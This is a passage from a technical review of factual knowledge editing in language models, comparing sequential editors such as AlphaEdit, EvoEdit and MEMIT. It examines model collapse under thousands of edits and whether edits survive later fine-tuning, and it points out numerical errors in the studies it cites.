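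This seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' own result on the same model and dataset, an edit success of 98.9% after 2,000 edits, but they added the edits in batches of 100. AlphaEdit solves for all the edits in a batch together, so their 2,000 edits changed the weights only 20 times. Results for "2,000 sequential edits" can therefore come from quite different tests.

Lyu and colleagues' method, EvoEdit, updates the projection P after every edit. It finds the new key's directions within the space P still leaves open to edits, puts them in a matrix Q, and replaces P with P − QQᵀ. Later edits then cannot change the value at that key, apart from small errors that arise because the method ignores very weak directions. With EvoEdit, the first 100 edits lost 2% in edit success and 7% in paraphrase success. After 10,000 edits in batches of 100, overall edit success was 98.3%, compared with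 66.8% for AlphaEdit.

However, protecting earlier edits leaves fewer free directions for later ones. In the two-dimensional example, the Apple edit would take the only free direction, so EvoEdit could not make the next edit. A real model has far more free directions, though still a finite number, and 10,000 edits did not exhaust them in Llama 3 8B.

### AlphaEdit at 10,000 edits

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed AlphaEdit's published edit success after 2,000 edits, then extended the test to 10,000 edits. The table gives edit success on CounterFact.

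| Model | Before editing (%) | 2,000 edits (%) | 5,000 edits (%) | 10,000 edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

The CounterFact rule only compares the new answer with the original one, so a model that ranked the two at random would score about 50%. A score of 48% therefore does not mean that about half of the edits survived. At 5,000 edits, all four models also scored about 50% on paraphrases and on questions about similar subjects. This looks more like the models breaking down than like later edits overwriting earlier ones.

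GPT-J's return to 97.8% is hard to explain, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is real or an evaluation error. The 5,000-edit results are more doubtful than the 10,000-edit ones. GPT-J's scores on general benchmarks declined gradually, with no sign of a collapse at 5,000 edits. Llama 3 8B's score after 10,000 edits, 69.4%, is also close to the 66.8% that Lyu and colleagues measured for AlphaEdit on the same model.

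Llama 3 8B clearly got worse overall. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, it also did much worse on XSTest, which checks that a model refuses unsafe requests but answers harmless ones that sound unsafe. Thousands of edits to ordinary facts can therefore unintentionally damage a model's safety behaviour.

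On two newer models, AlphaEdit failed even at 2,000 edits. Edit success was 48.9% on Phi-3 3.8B, barely above the unedited model's 46.4%, and 45.3% on Gemma 2 2B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that differences in architecture are the cause. Gemma 2, for example, rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state, and AlphaEdit's formula does not account for this. On Qwen2.5 3B, AlphaEdit reached 99.8% edit success, but Yang and colleagues saw the 7B version break down by 3,000 edits.

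### Why some editors make the model collapse

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, connect the collapse to growth in the edited weights. They measure this with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, and prove upper limits on how far it can rise over t edits:

- For editors that ignore earlier edits, such as ROME and the original MEMIT, the limit grows in proportion to t.
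- For editors that penalise changes to earlier edits, such as AlphaEdit, it grows with the logarithm of t.
- For their own batch-equivalent method, it stays constant.

A worst case with a single weight shows how much these methods differ. Suppose every key is 1, the ordinary knowledge to protect also amounts to a single key of 1, and every edit has a residual of 1. After 10,000 edits, an editor that ignores earlier edits will have moved the weight by 5,000, one that penalises changes to them by about 8.8, and the batch-equivalent method by just under 1.

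The batch-equivalent method gives the same result at every step as solving for all the edits so far in one batch. In its MEMIT version, the total change to the original weights is

Δ = BA⁻¹

Here A is the sum of kkᵀ over all edits, plus the matrix C₀, which protects ordinary knowledge. B is the sum of rkᵀ over all edits, where r is each edit's residual in the original model. A new edit adds one term to each sum, and Δ stays bounded because A and B grow at about the same rate. Liu and colleagues also write the method as a step-by-step update, in which each new edit first subtracts the change that earlier edits already make at its key. Their formula for AlphaEdit-style updates leaves out this correction.

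Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits one at a time and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top choice. On Llama 3 8B, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits, but MEMIT still worked when it made all 10,000 in one batch. The table shows results for the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT on Qwen3 8B with CounterFact edits.

| Number of edits | Edit success (%) | Paraphrase success (%) | MMLU (%) |
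|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 72.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 70.5 |

The model keeps working normally, but some edits still fail because even a batch solution can't fit thousands of overlapping keys exactly. Paraphrase success is also low from the start, so the method preserves edits but does little to extend them to new wordings.

With a version of MEMIT that penalises changes to earlier edits, the weight norm rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, and edit success and accuracy on a sentiment test fell sharply at the same point. The proven limits assume that keys and residuals stay below a fixed size, but both can grow as the weights grow. Each edit could then make the next change larger, which would explain why a model can work for thousands of edits and then fail suddenly. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove that weight growth causes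 the failure.

Several add-on methods shrink or filter each weight change to slow this growth. When Liu and colleagues tested them on AlphaEdit, the methods delayed the collapse by only a few hundred edits.

Batch-equivalent editing has practical limits too. The fastest way to compute it updates A⁻¹ and the weights recursively, but rounding errors built up and edit success after 10,000 edits fell to 81.2%, compared with 91.3% for batch editing. Recalculating the change from the original weights each time matched the batch result. The proof also doesn't cover editors such as standard MEMIT, in which a change to one layer alters the keys in the next. In that case, the method still reached an edit success of 93.8% when the target values came from the current model, compared with 92.1% for a single batch.

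Keeping edits outside the weights, as GRACE does, avoids this kind of interference, but the edits may not work on reworded prompts. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, GRACE had 100% edit success but only 13.8% paraphrase success. A batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit had 92.5% edit success and 71.4% paraphrase success.

### Fine-tuning on all the edits together

Yang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning's poor reputation as an editing method comes largely from the order of training. In editing studies, researchers usually train the model on one fact until it has learned it, then move on to the next without returning to earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning makes several passes over the whole dataset.

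Yang and colleagues compared the two on 1,000 zsRE facts, using a common fine-tuning editor called FT-M and changing only the order. Training in passes raised edit success from 75.3% to 99.7% on Llama 3 8B, from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral 7B, and from 58.7% to 99.8% on Qwen2.5 7B.

They also divided the 1,000 facts into five groups to see which ones Llama 3 lost. When the facts were edited one at a time, edit success at the end was 96% for the last group but only 51% for the first. After five passes over all the facts, every group reached 97% or higher. Some editors improved very little, including one that trains only on the last token of each answer, so order is not the only factor.

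Training in passes prevented damage to general ability only when Yang and colleagues also based each weight change on several facts at once and carefully chose which part of the model to train. The resulting method, LocFT-BF, made 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5 72B with 99.8% edit success and 57.6% paraphrase success. General ability fell from 64.8% to 62.5%.

Every pass trains the model on all the edits again, so this result does not show that old edits would survive new ones without that retraining. When a new edit arrives, Yang and colleagues suggest adding it to the full list and fine-tuning again, or waiting until there are enough new edits for a small batch. Batch-equivalent editing likewise carries every earlier edit forward in the sums A and B. Both approaches depend on a complete record of past edits. A developer who receives an edited model without that record cannot protect its edits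 in this way, and merging models that different people have edited raises a similar problem.

### Edits that contradict each other

Sometimes a later edit is supposed to replace an earlier one, for example when a company changes its chief executive twice. If both edits use the same key, ROME fully replaces the old answer with the new one, because the dot product of the keys is 1 and the earlier output v₁ becomes v₁ + (v₂ − v₁) = v₂.

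Methods that protect earlier edits can make a mistaken edit harder to undo. Suppose that in the two-dimensional example the Apple edit was a mistake, and the developer wants the key (1, 0) to return (1, 0) again. AlphaEdit's last penalty term penalizes any change at that key. If the other penalty is negligible, the best compromise moves the output only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), so Microsoft and Apple tie.

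Solving for both edits in one batch produces the same tie, and fine-tuning on both answers would push the model to give them equal probability. The developer has to remove the outdated edit from the record before adding the new one. With batch-equivalent editing this is simple in principle, because A and B are sums and the developer can subtract the old edit's terms.

Edits can also interfere with each other when the facts they insert are consistent. The key in a locate-then-edit method mainly identifies the subject, so edits to a person's birthplace and employer can have nearly the same key but need different values. Liu and colleagues list interference and overwriting between such edits as an unsolved problem. They also note that editing methods usually set each target value separately, without checking that the values are compatible.

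There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets do not control for how closely successive edits are related. A developer who keeps correcting facts about the same few people or products could therefore see more interference than the study's results suggest.

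## Do factual edits survive later fine-tuning?

Many factual edits do not survive fine-tuning, even when the new training data is unrelated to them. In some tests almost every edit still worked afterwards, but in others the model did little better than an unedited one.

Developers often fine-tune a model before using it for a particular job, and this may erase corrections made to the original model. Erasing malicious edits is useful, but any that survive can spread unnoticed to every model built on the edited one.

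### Results for three models

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, tested 216 combinations of model, editor, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. They made 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, and ran a few extra tests with MEND. They then trained the models on 170,000 mostly multiple-choice commonsense questions, using full fine-tuning, LoRA or DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of each weight matrix separately.

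The table shows edit success for 1,000 zsRE facts. An edit counts only if the new answer is the model's top choice.

| Model and editor | Before editing (%) | After editing (%) | After LoRA (%) | After DoRA (%) | After full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 23.5 | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 23.5 | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 32.8 | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
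| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 32.8 | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 45.6 | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 45.6 | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

Averaged over these models, editors and all three edit counts, edit success on zsRE fell by 29.88% with LoRA, 28.71% with DoRA and 38.10% with full fine-tuning. These are relative falls, so a drop from 50% to 40% counts as 20%. The paper's text swaps the LoRA and DoRA averages, but its detailed results fit the order given here.

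The losses varied widely. GPT-J lost 15.93% of its edit success on average, compared with 39.92% for Llama 2 and 40.84% for GPT-2 XL. After 1,000 edits to GPT-J, full fine-tuning lowered edit success by less than half a percentage point. When GPT-J was edited with MEMIT, the loss from LoRA fine-tuning grew with the number of edits, from about 10 points after 100 edits to 15 after 1,000 and 30 after 10,000.

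The drop in AlphaEdit's score on Llama 2, from 93.23% to 50.45% under LoRA, understates how much of the editing was lost. Without any editing, Llama 2 gave the desired answer to 45.61% of the zsRE questions before LoRA training and 46.92% after it. The edits therefore added about 48 points before fine-tuning and less than 4 points after it. MEMIT's edits to Llama 2 seem to hold up better only because few of them had worked in the first place.

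### Is full fine-tuning worse than LoRA?

Full fine-tuning weakens edits the most on average, but this result depends on Llama 2, where the training seems to have damaged factual knowledge in general. Cheng and colleagues also fully fine-tuned an unedited Llama 2 model. On CounterFact, the share of cases in which it gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one rose from 11.37% to 45%. On questions about similar subjects, the share in which it gave the true answer the higher probability fell from 91.36% to 50%, the level expected by chance.

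Without Llama 2, the average loss is about 20% for full fine-tuning and 32% for LoRA. But full fine-tuning also taught the models less. The unedited GPT-J averaged 37.41% on the commonsense tasks after full fine-tuning, compared with 64.24% after LoRA. More edits may have survived full fine-tuning only because it had less effect on the models, so these results don't show that it is safer. A fair comparison would train each model to the same score on the new tasks and then count the edits that remained.

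### Do some editors make more durable edits?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's edits are easier to remove than MEMIT's. The evidence is strong on Llama 2. After 1,000 CounterFact edits, both editors had at least 99% edit success, but LoRA fine-tuning lowered it to 94% for MEMIT and 52.4% for AlphaEdit.

The order is reversed on GPT-2 XL, where MEMIT's success fell from 93.4% to 78.4% in the same test and AlphaEdit's fell from 100% to 89.3%. On GPT-J, both editors still had at least 99% edit success after LoRA. These results give a developer little reason to choose one editor over the other for its resistance to fine-tuning without testing the model in question.

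Fine-tuning also weakened MEND's edits. In Llama 2, DoRA lowered their success on 1,000 zsRE facts from 71.15% to 53.02%. On CounterFact, MEND's edit success was below 1% even before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had almost no successful edits to undo.

Fine-tuning tends to weaken an edit more on rewordings of the edited question than on the question itself. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J with MEMIT, LoRA fine-tuning lowered edit success by about 5 points, from 99.10% to 94.34%, and paraphrase success by about 12 points, from 88.66% to 76.27%. Retesting only the original prompts can therefore overstate how well the edits hold up for users.

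### Errors in the published results

Some of this study's figures cannot be right, because the main results give identical scores for 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 2 on zsRE and on CounterFact. The 94% above comes from the appendix, which gives different scores for CounterFact.

When GPT-J and Llama 2 are each given 100 AlphaEdit edits and then fine-tuned with DoRA, all three reported zsRE scores match those from before fine-tuning to two decimal places. Fine-tuning is unlikely to leave every score unchanged, so someone probably copied the earlier numbers by mistake. If so, the average drop in scores reported for DoRA is too small, and its slight advantage over LoRA may not be real.

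The results for Llama 3.1 8B, the newest model that Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned, are the least credible. One success rate is negative (−2.31%), and 44 of the 48 scores after LoRA end in .12. Ordinary measurements would not look like this, so the study has no usable evidence on that model.

The general finding that fine-tuning can erase edits is safer, because many of the other results show large losses and a separate study by Wen and Zhang found them too. Small differences between methods are much less reliable. The results also don't clearly support Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that larger models keep their edits better. Llama 2 is slightly larger than GPT-J but lost far more of its edits.

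### The edit flip ratio

Fine-tuning can break successful edits, but it sometimes also makes failed edits work, so a fall in edit success can understate how many edits stopped working. Cheng and colleagues therefore introduced the edit flip ratio, the share of successful edits that fail after fine-tuning.

Suppose a developer makes 100 edits and 90 of them work. After fine-tuning, 20 of those 90 fail, but 6 of the other 10 start to work. Edit success falls 14 percentage points to 76%, while the edit flip ratio is 20 out of 90, or 22%. The flip ratio is more useful for safety edits, because an unrelated correction that starts to work doesn't make up for losing an edit that blocked a dangerous answer.

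An edit success rate can rise after fine-tuning even if some edits stop working. In GPT-2 XL, MEMIT's success rate on 1,000 zsRE facts rose from 77.85% to 81.22% after full fine-tuning. More edits must have started working than stopped, but you can't tell from the two rates how many did each.

The flip ratios that Cheng and colleagues report for GPT-J are inconsistent with their success rates. All 100 CounterFact edits made with MEMIT worked both before and after LoRA, so none can have flipped from success to failure, but the reported flip ratio is 3%. With 1,000 zsRE edits, success fell from 99.10% to 84.53%, so at least 14.7% of the working edits must have failed, but the reported ratio is 5.51%. The two measures may have used different rules for success in practice, such as partial credit for matching tokens.

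If each edit either works or fails, the success rates still set a lower limit on the flip ratio, which can't be smaller than the relative fall in edit success. On that assumption, LoRA fine-tuning undid at least 46% of the edits that had worked among AlphaEdit's 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 2.

### What the model answers afterwards

Cheng and colleagues also read individual answers and sorted the edits into four types. Stable edits work before and after fine-tuning, erased edits work only before it, emergent edits work only after it, and impossible edits never work. The table gives some of their examples.

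| Type | Question | Original answer | Intended new answer | After editing | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Official religion of Edwin of Northumbria | Christianity | Islam | Islam | Islam |
| Erased | Where Laurent Cars worked | Paris | Philadelphia | Philadelphia | London |
| Erased | Where *Savdhaan India @ 11* was created | India | Poland | Poland | India |
| Emergent | Native language of Symeon of Polotsk | Russian | French | Russian | French |
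| Impossible | Priyankara Wickramasinghe's date of birth | no date | 12 May 1977 | 1 May 1977 | 1 May 1977 |

When fine-tuning erases an edit, the model often gives an answer of the same kind that is neither the original nor the edited one, such as London in the Laurent Cars example or "Intel" in Wen and Zhang's Windows Mobile example. But fine-tuning returned the *Savdhaan India* edit to its original answer, so a developer who has replaced a dangerous answer can't count on the model to give a harmless one after fine-tuning.

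If fine-tuning replaces an edited answer with a third answer, the edit can still pass the CounterFact rule, as the Windows Mobile edit did. This may be partly why fine-tuning seems to do less damage on CounterFact. With 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, LoRA lowered edit success by one point on CounterFact and about 15 points on zsRE. But the two datasets contain different facts, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

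Cheng and colleagues noticed that stable edits tended to have common words as their new answers, such as "English", "Islam" and "piano", and they suggest that common answers last longer. One of the erased edits had a rare answer, "Lecanorales" (an order of fungi), but others had the common answers "Philadelphia" and "Poland". Cheng and colleagues don't report how many edits fall into each type, so the examples aren't enough to tell whether common answers do last longer.

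### Are edited facts more fragile than original ones?

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget unedited facts (catastrophic forgetting), so edits might be no more fragile than the rest of the model's knowledge. Cheng and colleagues tried to rule this out by showing that their fine-tuned models did well on the commonsense tasks. But they had just trained the models on those tasks, so good scores are weak evidence about what the models had forgotten.

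Wen and Zhang made the comparison directly, using 50 facts from CounterFact that they edited and another 100 that they left alone. To select facts the model had learned well, they required the true answer's probability to be at least 0.1 higher than that of the next most likely answer. On GPT-2 XL, the true answers in the two groups had nearly the same average probability before editing, 0.407 and 0.409. The groups shared no subjects, relations or answers.

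Wen and Zhang edited the first group with ROME, MEMIT, MALMEN or ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer. They edited ten facts at a time with MEMIT and one at a time with the other methods. Every edit worked at the start. They then fine-tuned the models on data from which they had removed any text containing keywords from the tested facts. They measured the retention rate, which is the share of facts for which the model's first meaningful word was still correct, counting the new answer as correct for edited facts.

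The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B after instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of questions and good answers. Wen and Zhang used up to 100,000 examples and trained each model until it reached the same test-set loss, a measure of prediction error.

| Editor | Edited facts kept (%) | Original facts kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4 | 82.4 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 63.4 | 83.1 |
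| MALMEN | 81.5 | 81.7 |

The ROME figure comes from only 50 edited facts, so it could be off by about 13 points in either direction, but that is much too small to explain the 45-point gap. In GPT-2 XL, the original facts lasted longer than the ROME edits even though they had an average probability of about 60%, compared with above 99% for the new answers just after editing.

MALMEN's edits were the exception and lasted about as well as the original facts. The choice of layers may also have helped, because Wen and Zhang used MALMEN on the model's last six layers and the other two methods on early layers.

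In the GPT-2 XL tests, editing immediately reduced retention of the original facts from 100% to about 80%, and fine-tuning hardly changed it after that. Editing may have removed the weakest original facts before fine-tuning began, which would make the remaining ones look especially robust. However, when Wen and Zhang fine-tuned a model without editing it first, it also kept about 80% of the original facts.

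The edited facts were also false while the original ones were true, and this difference between the groups is harder to dismiss. Ordinary text can support a true fact indirectly, even without mentioning its keywords, and the model has learned many other things that agree with it. A false claim, such as Apple developing Windows Mobile, lacks this support. An edit that corrects a real mistake might therefore last longer than these results suggest, but Wen and Zhang's study tested no such edits.

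### The kind of training matters

Wen and Zhang tried four kinds of fine-tuning on GPT-2 XL:

- 60,000 passages of web text
- 3,000 short factual statements that the model had previously got wrong
- 25,000 film reviews, which the model had to label as positive or negative
- 10,000 examples of instructions and answers

Training again stopped at a fixed target for each task, such as 95% accuracy on the film reviews. Models edited with ROME and MEMIT kept the fewest edits after training on the web text, the film reviews or the instructions. MEMIT did worse than ROME, possibly because it wrote ten facts into the model at once. MALMEN's edits again lasted about as well as the original facts on these three tasks.

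Fine-tuning on the factual statements gave a different ranking. ROME now kept the most edits, and MALMEN's edits held up worse than the original facts. The statements came from CounterFact and had the same short format as the edited facts. Wen and Zhang suspect that ROME ties an edit to this format, so that training on similar sentences helps to preserve it. Whatever the cause, an edit that survives one kind of fine-tuning may fail after another, so a developer can conclude little about other kinds from testing only one.

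Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned edited models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. After 100 zsRE edits to GPT-J with MEMIT, followed by fine-tuning with DoRA, edit success was 75.56% with HotpotQA and 89.87% with the commonsense questions. Training on fact-rich text could damage edits more, but Cheng and colleagues say that poorly chosen training settings might also explain the difference. They ran only six such comparisons, and in two of them the commonsense figures don't match their main results.

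Later training also affects how well models retain facts they learned through training rather than editing. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught models one set of facts after another. Changing the training data for the later facts affected retention more than changing the data for the original fact. Models also generally retained more with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's predictions for them, than with supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers. If edits behave the same way, developers could protect them partly by choosing a form of later training that causes less forgetting, but the study did not test this on edited models.

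### Newer models and other forms of training

The usable results come from GPT-2 XL (2019), GPT-J (2021), Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024), in sizes from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Today's leading models are far more capable, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test on them.

Editors often fail on newer models before any fine-tuning takes place, which makes it hard to test whether edits survive it. Cheng and colleagues planned to include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model from 2025, but MEMIT barely worked on it. After 100 zsRE edits, success was at most 31.19%, compared with 24.69% for the unedited model, and after 10,000 edits it was below 4%, so they left out the fine-tuning tests. A small test would have been possible on CounterFact, where success after 100 edits reached up to 97% by the looser rule. Ren and colleagues found that 100 edits in a row with most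 editors that change the weights brought reasoning models' accuracy on reasoning tests close to zero, though AlphaEdit did less damage.

Both fine-tuning studies trained models to reproduce given text or labels. Neither tested whether edits survive preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that people or other models rate more highly, or reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Developers now commonly add both methods.

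*EtCon* (2025) first writes new facts into a model's weights with a restricted form of fine-tuning, then trains the model by reinforcement learning to use those facts when it writes out a full answer. Because this training reinforces the new facts, the results don't show how well the edits would last if a developer later used reinforcement learning to teach the model something else, such as programming.

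## Why does fine-tuning erase edits, and can this be prevented?

Fine-tuning erases an edit when it changes the model's scores enough that the new answer no longer scores highest. Edits seem especially vulnerable because the new answer's lead depends on a few layers, whereas many layers probably support a fact learned in pre-training. The best-tested protection is to freeze the edited layer and every layer before it, but this slows fine-tuning, and the evidence comes from single edits.

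### When an edit survives

Right after an edit, the matrix W′ returns the value v∗ for the key k∗. Fine-tuning adds some matrix D to W′ (with LoRA, D is the product BA), so the layer now returns

(W′ + D)k∗ = v∗ + Dk∗

The edit lasts as long as the shift Dk∗ reduces the new answer's lead over each other answer by less than the full lead. Even a large shift leaves the edit intact if it raises all the scores equally.

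In the two-dimensional example, the Apple edit left W′ with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Suppose fine-tuning adds a matrix D with rows (0.3, 0) and (−0.3, 0).

| Key | Scores after editing (Microsoft, Apple) | Shift | Scores after fine-tuning | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the editing prompt | 0, 1 | 0.3, −0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 | Apple |
| (0.8, 0.6), a rewording | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.24, −0.24 | 0.84, 0.56 | Microsoft |

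The model goes back to the old answer on the reworded prompt, even though the shift there is smaller, because Apple led by only 0.2. This could be why fine-tuning usually lowers paraphrase success more than edit success.

The same arithmetic gives the smallest change that could overturn each answer. Both keys have length one, so D can change the lead by at most √2 times D's Frobenius norm. Overturning the answer to the editing prompt therefore takes a norm of at least 0.71 (1/√2), while a norm of 0.14 can be enough to overturn the answer to the rewording. The D in the example has a norm of 0.42.

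Training the earlier layers can also change the key. If k∗ becomes k∗ + e, the edited layer returns

(W′ + D)(k∗ + e) = v∗ + Dk∗ + W′e + De

Freezing the edited matrix makes D zero, but the term W′e remains. For instance, if fine-tuning the earlier layers changes the key from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the model answers "Microsoft" again even though the edited matrix is unchanged. Training the later layers can also change how much v∗ contributes to the answer.

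A large lead can disappear quickly, as it did after the Windows Mobile edit. The gap between two answers' raw scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Based on the probabilities that Wen and Zhang report, the raw score for "Apple" was more than 6 points above that for "Intel" just after the edit. After 0.4 passes through the web text, the lead was 0.5 points, and after 0.8 passes, "Intel" was ahead by 0.4 points.

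### Does fine-tuning simply change more?

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, a revised version of their fine-tuning study, that fine-tuning overwhelms edits because it changes a model's hidden states more than editing does. They compared the original model's hidden states, layer by layer, with those of edited and fine-tuned versions. Editing changed the states mainly from the edited layers onwards, while fine-tuning changed them across more of the model.

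On average, editing alone changed GPT-2 XL's hidden states by 0.04, and editing followed by fine-tuning changed them by 0.16. The figures were 0.14 and 0.21 for GPT-J, and 0.21 and 0.24 for Llama 2. Fine-tuning added less change in Llama 2 than in GPT-J, yet Llama 2 lost far more of its edits, so the size of the change does not explain the losses. The figures also contain errors, such as an average similarity of 0.09 for Llama 2, which is below the reported minimum of 0.44.

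A change in hidden states also matters only if it occurs on prompts about the edited facts. Cheng and colleagues plotted GPT-J's hidden states in two dimensions, with and without fine-tuning. The two sets of states formed separate groups on prompts from the training tasks but overlapped on prompts about edited facts. This suggests that much of the change occurs on prompts where it can't affect the edits, although a two-dimensional plot can hide small shifts.

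Cheng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning and editing move hidden states in nearly perpendicular directions. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.02 for GPT-2 XL, 0.15 for GPT-J and 0.08 for Llama 2, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. They say this helps explain why fine-tuning overwrites edits.

But a perpendicular shift doesn't reverse an edit. In the two-dimensional example, the edit changed the layer's output by (−1, 1). A shift of (0.5, 0.5) is perpendicular to that and raises both scores equally, so Apple still scores higher. With a third score for Intel, the edit's change becomes (−1, 1, 0), and the perpendicular shift (0, 0, 1.2) makes Intel the top answer. Perpendicular shifts could explain why a third answer so often replaces the edited one, but not why the original sometimes returns. Finding that a shift is nearly perpendicular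 is weak evidence even for the first explanation, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

The same study also suggests that some edits change the hidden states so little that fine-tuning can easily erase them. A small change may well leave the new answer only slightly more probable than the alternatives. But Wen and Zhang's ROME edits started with average probabilities above 99% and still disappeared, so a small margin on the editing prompt can't be the whole explanation.

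### AlphaEdit's unused directions

AlphaEdit writes its edits in directions that the keys of ordinary facts barely use. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this makes the edits fragile, because the training loss hardly depends on the weights in those directions, so fine-tuning can overwrite them.

This explanation is incomplete, because if the loss doesn't depend on those weights, its gradient won't change them either. In plain gradient descent, each training token changes the matrix by a multiple of gkᵀ, where k is the token's key and g is the gradient at the layer's output. The resulting shift in the value at the edited key k∗ is proportional to kᵀk∗, so training on the key (0, 1) would leave the value at (1, 0) unchanged.

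LoRA could disturb unused directions by accident. It usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. Suppose the inner width is 1 and A stays at (1, 1). Then D = BA has two identical columns, so any change trained for the key (0, 1) applies in full to the key (1, 0). Real LoRA matrices are wider, so less of the change would carry over. With full fine-tuning, optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient of each weight separately, which can enlarge changes in rarely used directions. The new training data may also use directions that Wikipedia facts don't.

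AlphaEdit's edits were more fragile than MEMIT's in some tests but not in others, so the measurements don't settle whether the explanation is right. The most striking result in its favour comes from full fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL after 100 CounterFact edits, when edit success stayed at 97% for MEMIT but fell from 100% to 19% for AlphaEdit. However, the fine-tuned AlphaEdit model's edit success and its specificity, 79.4%, were exactly the same as those of a GPT-2 XL model that Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned without editing. Either fine-tuning wiped out every effect of the edits, or someone started the training from an unedited copy by mistake.

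### Facts that depend on a few layers

Wen and Zhang propose that edits are fragile because they are stored in one or a few layers and often rely on a single wording of the fact. The model learned its original facts from many different texts and probably stores them across many layers.

Spreading a fact across several layers could help it survive fine-tuning, because random changes to the layers partly cancel out. Suppose ten layers each provide a tenth of an original fact's lead, and fine-tuning randomly raises or lowers each contribution by 60%. The total lead would typically change by about 19% (60% divided by √10). If one layer provided the whole lead, the lead would change by 60%.

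To test the idea, Wen and Zhang edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, using either ROME or ordinary fine-tuning, and then fine-tuned only the layers after layer 10, 20, 30 or 40. The more layers they froze, the more edits survived. When they trained only the layers after 40, the model kept edited facts about as well as original ones.

They then edited layer 10 and trained five consecutive layers at a time, moving this window through the model. The fewest edits survived when the window was centred on layer 10. The original facts survived about equally well whichever layers they trained, as one would expect if many layers support those facts.

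However, spreading an edit over more layers doesn't always help it last. MEMIT and MALMEN each changed six layers of GPT-2 XL, but only MALMEN's edits outlasted ROME's in most tests. The position of the edit or the way MALMEN computes it may matter more than the number of layers.

### Does freezing the edited layers help?

Cheng and colleagues report the opposite of Wen and Zhang's result. In their test of 100 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, edit success was 96% before fine-tuning and 98% after training all the layers with DoRA, but 72% when they froze the edited layers and trained only the others. They conclude that training only the unedited layers erases more edits than training the whole model, and they repeat this in the abstract of the 2026 version.

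The comparison is almost certainly wrong, because it uses figures for a different model, GPT-2 XL. The 98% and the 90.55% for 1,000 edits match the paper's results for that model after DoRA, and the 96% "before fine-tuning" matches its result after LoRA. In the paper's main results, training all the layers of Llama 2 with DoRA lowered edit success from 100% to 61% with 100 edits, and from 99.1% to 56.9% with 1,000.

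The scores for training only some of the layers seem to come from Llama 2. Those models averaged well above 60% on the commonsense tasks, while GPT-2 XL never reached 40% in any of the study's tests.

The table uses the correct all-layer scores for Llama 2 and adds two smaller tests on GPT-J. Each task score is an average over the eight commonsense tasks, recalculated because most of the published averages for GPT-J are copies of those for Llama 2.

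| Model and edits | Score | All layers trained (%) | Only edited layers trained (%) | Only other layers trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 AlphaEdit edits, CounterFact | Edit success | 61.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| | Tasks | 80.3 | 68.1 | 79.2 |
| Llama 2, 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, CounterFact | Edit success | 56.9 | 57.8 | 60.3 |
| | Tasks | 80.0 | 68.2 | 73.0 |
| GPT-J, 100 MEMIT edits, zsRE | Edit success | 89.9 | 95.8 | 86.4 |
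| | Tasks | 67.1 | 40.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT-J, 100 AlphaEdit edits, CounterFact | Edit success | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Tasks | 67.8 | 44.4 | 56.7 |

With the right baseline, freezing the edited layers of Llama 2 preserved slightly more edits than training all layers. The gain was 11 percentage points with 100 edits, which could partly be chance, and 3 points with 1,000. On GPT-J, freezing made no difference in one test and reduced the share of surviving edits by about 3 points in the other. Freezing only the edited layers therefore gives little protection, but there is no good evidence that it is worse than training all layers.

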